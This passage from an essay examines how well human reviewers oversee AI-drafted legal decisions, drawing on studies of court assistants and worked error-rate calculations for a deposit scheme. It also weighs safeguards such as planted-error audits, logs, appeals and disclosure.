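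The researchers first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a debt too old to claim, and that in 10% the court should have reduced the amount. Among 92 requests chosen at random, the court had rejected none on the grounds the researchers examined, although six had disqualifying defects. Human reviewers had come to approve requests almost automatically, even with no AI to defer to.

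Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant on the language model GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and highlights the passages in the file that support its answer. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly chose which of them could use the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, spending up to ten minutes on each. The first two rows below follow from the gains the researchers report, and the last two from their detection rates.

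| Result | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the average requirement | 88% | 94% |
| Time on the average requirement | 49 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Disqualifying defects caught | 8 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Excessive claims caught | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |

The overall gains in accuracy and speed are statistically significant, but there were too few defects to draw firm conclusions about any one type. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had got right, which is automation bias. These losses were smaller than the gains from the assistant's correct recommendations.

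The assistant alone did better than the unaided students on all seven requirements. Students who used it did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven, but the difference was not statistically significant. The human reviewer may have added something, but most of the improvement came from the software. Students missed half of the six defects in the company's proof that it owned the debt, with or without help.

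These results may not carry over to a busy court. The students were new to the work, had more than twice as long as court staff, and knew that no real debtor would suffer from their mistakes. They also mostly had to find dates, names and sums in a file. Highlighting the right page helps with that, but would help less with deciding whether Hannah Doyle used her carpet reasonably.

A much larger trial took place in Pakistan's courts, which had 2.26 million pending cases at the end of 2024 and fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. Ash, Mehmood and Goessmann, in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 judges in 118 courts into three groups. One group received JudgeGPT, an assistant that searches Pakistani case law, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and general training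 on technology and law, and the third received only the general training. Judges trained to use JudgeGPT were more likely to adopt it and kept using it for longer.

The specific training covered bias, hallucinations and the need to verify answers. Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that by the time 487 judges had completed it, the number of resolved cases had risen by 6.3% in the median district and appeal rates had fallen slightly. The trial is valuable because it involved working judges and real cases. But appeal rates are a poor measure of quality, since many litigants can't afford to appeal or don't notice the judge's error. The figures also don't measure how often a judge followed wrong advice.

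AI advice does not always improve decisions. Sermig's *Your Honor* describes a study by Ben-Michael and colleagues of American judges who for a time received a score for each defendant's risk of reoffending or missing trial. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the scores did not make the judges' decisions more accurate and uniform. A bare score gives a judge nothing to verify, whereas the Los Angeles assistant pointed to a page. That may explain part of the difference, although the two tasks also differed in most other ways.

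### 120 drafts in six hours

Suppose an English deposit scheme has software draft every award and gives one reviewer 120 drafts to check in a six-hour day. She has 360 ÷ 120 = 3 minutes for each. Assume that 5% of the drafts are wrong and that she notices 40% of those errors:

- wrong drafts: 5% × 120 = 6
- errors she catches: 40% × 6 = 2.4
- errors that pass: 6 − 2.4 = 3.6 a day

Over 220 working days, about 790 wrong awards would go out under her name. Floudas, in *'Judement is Turned Backwards and Justice Standeth Afar Off'*, predicts a similar problem in courts, where human review would soon turn into rubber-stamping. He calls the idea that one person could audit thousands of computer rulings a day an "administrative fantasy". He offers no measurements, but the four-minute reviews in Los Angeles make his prediction credible even at much smaller volumes.

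The reviewer changes 2.4 of her 120 drafts a day, or 2%. She would change the same number if the software were wrong in only 2% of drafts and she caught every error. The scheme's managers might therefore not notice the problem, and may conclude that the software is nearly always right.

Experiments that measure agreement have a similar problem, because agreeing with an AI is a fault only when its recommendation is wrong. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendations. It also measured participants' accuracy, and the agreement figure has to be read alongside that.

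A scheme can measure how well its reviewer checks drafts by planting errors. Staff take old files with known answers, put a mistake into each draft, and mix a few into her daily work. The mistake might be calculating Doyle's share from a carpet life of ten years instead of five, or overlooking a photograph. If she catches 40 of 100 planted errors over a month, her catch rate is about 40%, with a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way.

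The scheme can then estimate how many errors a reviewer missed. If she correctly changes 2.4 real drafts a day and catches 40% of the planted errors, the real drafts probably contained 2.4 ÷ 0.4 = 6 errors a day, of which she missed 3.6. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Staff would have to remove the test files before anyone received an award. The method suits a deposit scheme better than a court, where judges might see secret tests by administrators as a threat to their independence.

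### Ways to organise the review

A scheme could have the reviewer decide before she sees the software's draft. *Man and machine* (2026) surveys research on judges that includes evidence of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure one has already seen. An adjudicator who reads "£300" at the top of a draft may start looking for reasons to agree. If she first records her own award and a sentence of reasons, she has exercised her own judgment, and the software can then flag what she missed. She also keeps the benefit that Sheehan saw in writing reasons.

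Deciding first takes time, however, and she may then defend her own answer against a better draft. As a compromise, the scheme could hide the draft in a random tenth of files and compare the results. If those 12 files took 12 minutes each, they would use 144 minutes, leaving two minutes for each of the other 108. Unless the scheme gave her fewer files, this check would make the rest of her work worse.

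Worledge and colleagues cite research in which a model's free-form explanations made people rely more on its wrong answers, while links to relevant evidence helped them catch mistakes. For Doyle's case, this suggests that a draft linking directly to the photograph of the mark in the inventory would be better than one with three persuasive paragraphs about wear and tear. But a reviewer may look only at the linked evidence and miss an important page that the software left out.

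Giving reviewers more time is the simplest improvement, but also the most expensive. The research assistants who audited the Los Angeles files took an average of 14.1 minutes per case. Reviewing 30,000 requests a year would take 2,000 hours at four minutes each and 7,050 hours at 14.1 minutes. A court could reserve the longer review for larger debts or for files in which the software reports a problem, but relying on the software's reports would miss the errors it doesn't detect.

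Disclosure to the parties is more controversial. Under New Zealand's guidance, judges need not disclose their use of a chatbot, and England's guidance is similar. Guidelines from a Council of Europe body in December 2025, however, state that parties have a right to know which parts of a decision involved AI assistance. Webber Wentzel found no binding rule anywhere that requires judges to disclose AI use. South Africa may adopt one. According to press reports, a draft policy there would require judges to identify the tool and its contribution whenever that contribution was material.

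Disclosure would have confirmed or dispelled the father's suspicion in *FJL v TGO*. The arguments against it are that judges don't disclose what their clerks contributed, and that a losing party might appeal over any mention of AI, however trivial. Requiring disclosure only of material contributions reduces that risk, but leaves the judge to decide what was material. Such a rule also depends on judges' honesty, so it needs penalties for those who conceal their use of AI.

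Logs would make concealment harder. The system could record which version of the software wrote the draft, when the reviewer opened each document, and what she changed. A record that she approved an award eleven seconds after opening the file would be strong evidence that she hadn't judged it. A gap of eleven minutes would be much weaker evidence that she had, because she may have left the file open while doing something else. Judges also have a legitimate interest in keeping their deliberations private, and Quebec law requires arbitrators to keep theirs secret. One solution is to seal the log and let only an appeal court or disciplinary body open it.

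The last safeguard is an appeal to a person who has not seen the draft. She should receive the original file but not the award, which may repeat the draft almost word for word. This gives Doyle a fresh decision, and it costs the scheme little if few parties appeal. But an appeal helps only people who file one. In Los Angeles, 94% of debt defendants never respond to the claim, so most people with a wrong judgment against them would never reach the second reviewer.

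Testing the whole system does more for such people than reviewing individual files. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that a person be able to override a high-risk system, but being able to override it does not show how often that person misses errors. Caputo points out that one audit of a system can serve many decisions, so the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the number of cases. Green's proposal has a similar advantage because it puts the burden on the agency before anyone receives a wrong decision.

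### The human judge and human error

Jonathan Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, thinks judging should remain with people however well the software works. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* summarises an article he wrote in June 2026. He welcomes AI that helps judges find their way through huge files, especially in fraud cases, but says it cannot empathise with people's "aspirations, their failings and their follies". He considers a judge's impressions and moral and emotional responses part of the job. He also believes people accept defeat more readily from a human than from a machine, and he wants courts to be open about any use of AI.

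Sumption's claim about acceptance has some support from experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which participants rated human judges as fairer than equally competent algorithms. His claim about empathy is harder to apply to review. A judge who spends a day with the parties can respond to their failings and follies, but a reviewer who spends three minutes on each draft has little chance to. His reasons therefore support keeping the hearing with a person much more than they support having a person approve work done by software.

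Courts that rely on human judges as a safeguard also have to give them the means to do the job. Gabrielle Appleby, an Australian law professor, writes in *Returning to the Human Judge in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that she has studied since 2012 how to regulate and support judges as key constitutional actors. In the United States, 45% of the federal judges surveyed said that court administrators had not provided any training in AI, according to Law360.

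The reply to Sumption is that human judges bring their own errors to a case. *Man and machine* lists studies of hindsight bias, bias against people outside the judge's own group, and extreme differences between judges deciding randomly assigned asylum cases. Some judges seem to commit the gambler's fallacy, becoming less likely to grant a request because they granted the previous one. GPT-5 made no errors, as the experimenters defined them, in the test by Posner and Saran that judges often failed.

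A reviewer can therefore make good drafts worse. In the deposit scheme, 114 of the 120 drafts are correct. If the reviewer wrongly changes 3% of those, she adds about 3.4 errors a day while removing 2.4, so the scheme would issue fewer wrong awards without her. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

where *e* is the share of drafts that are wrong, *c* is the share of those that she corrects, and *w* is the share of correct drafts that she spoils. With the scheme's figures, she does more good than harm as long as she spoils fewer than about one correct draft in 48. If better software reduced the share of wrong drafts from 5% to 1%, and she still caught 40% of them, she could spoil no more than about one in 250.

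Like the error formula in *Noise*, this formula assumes that each case has a right answer. The scheme could let the reviewer change a draft only if she identifies the evidence or rule that the software got wrong. She would wrongly change fewer correct drafts, but she could no longer waive a small charge for a tenant because the standard deduction seemed harsh. Sumption wants judges to have that kind of response.
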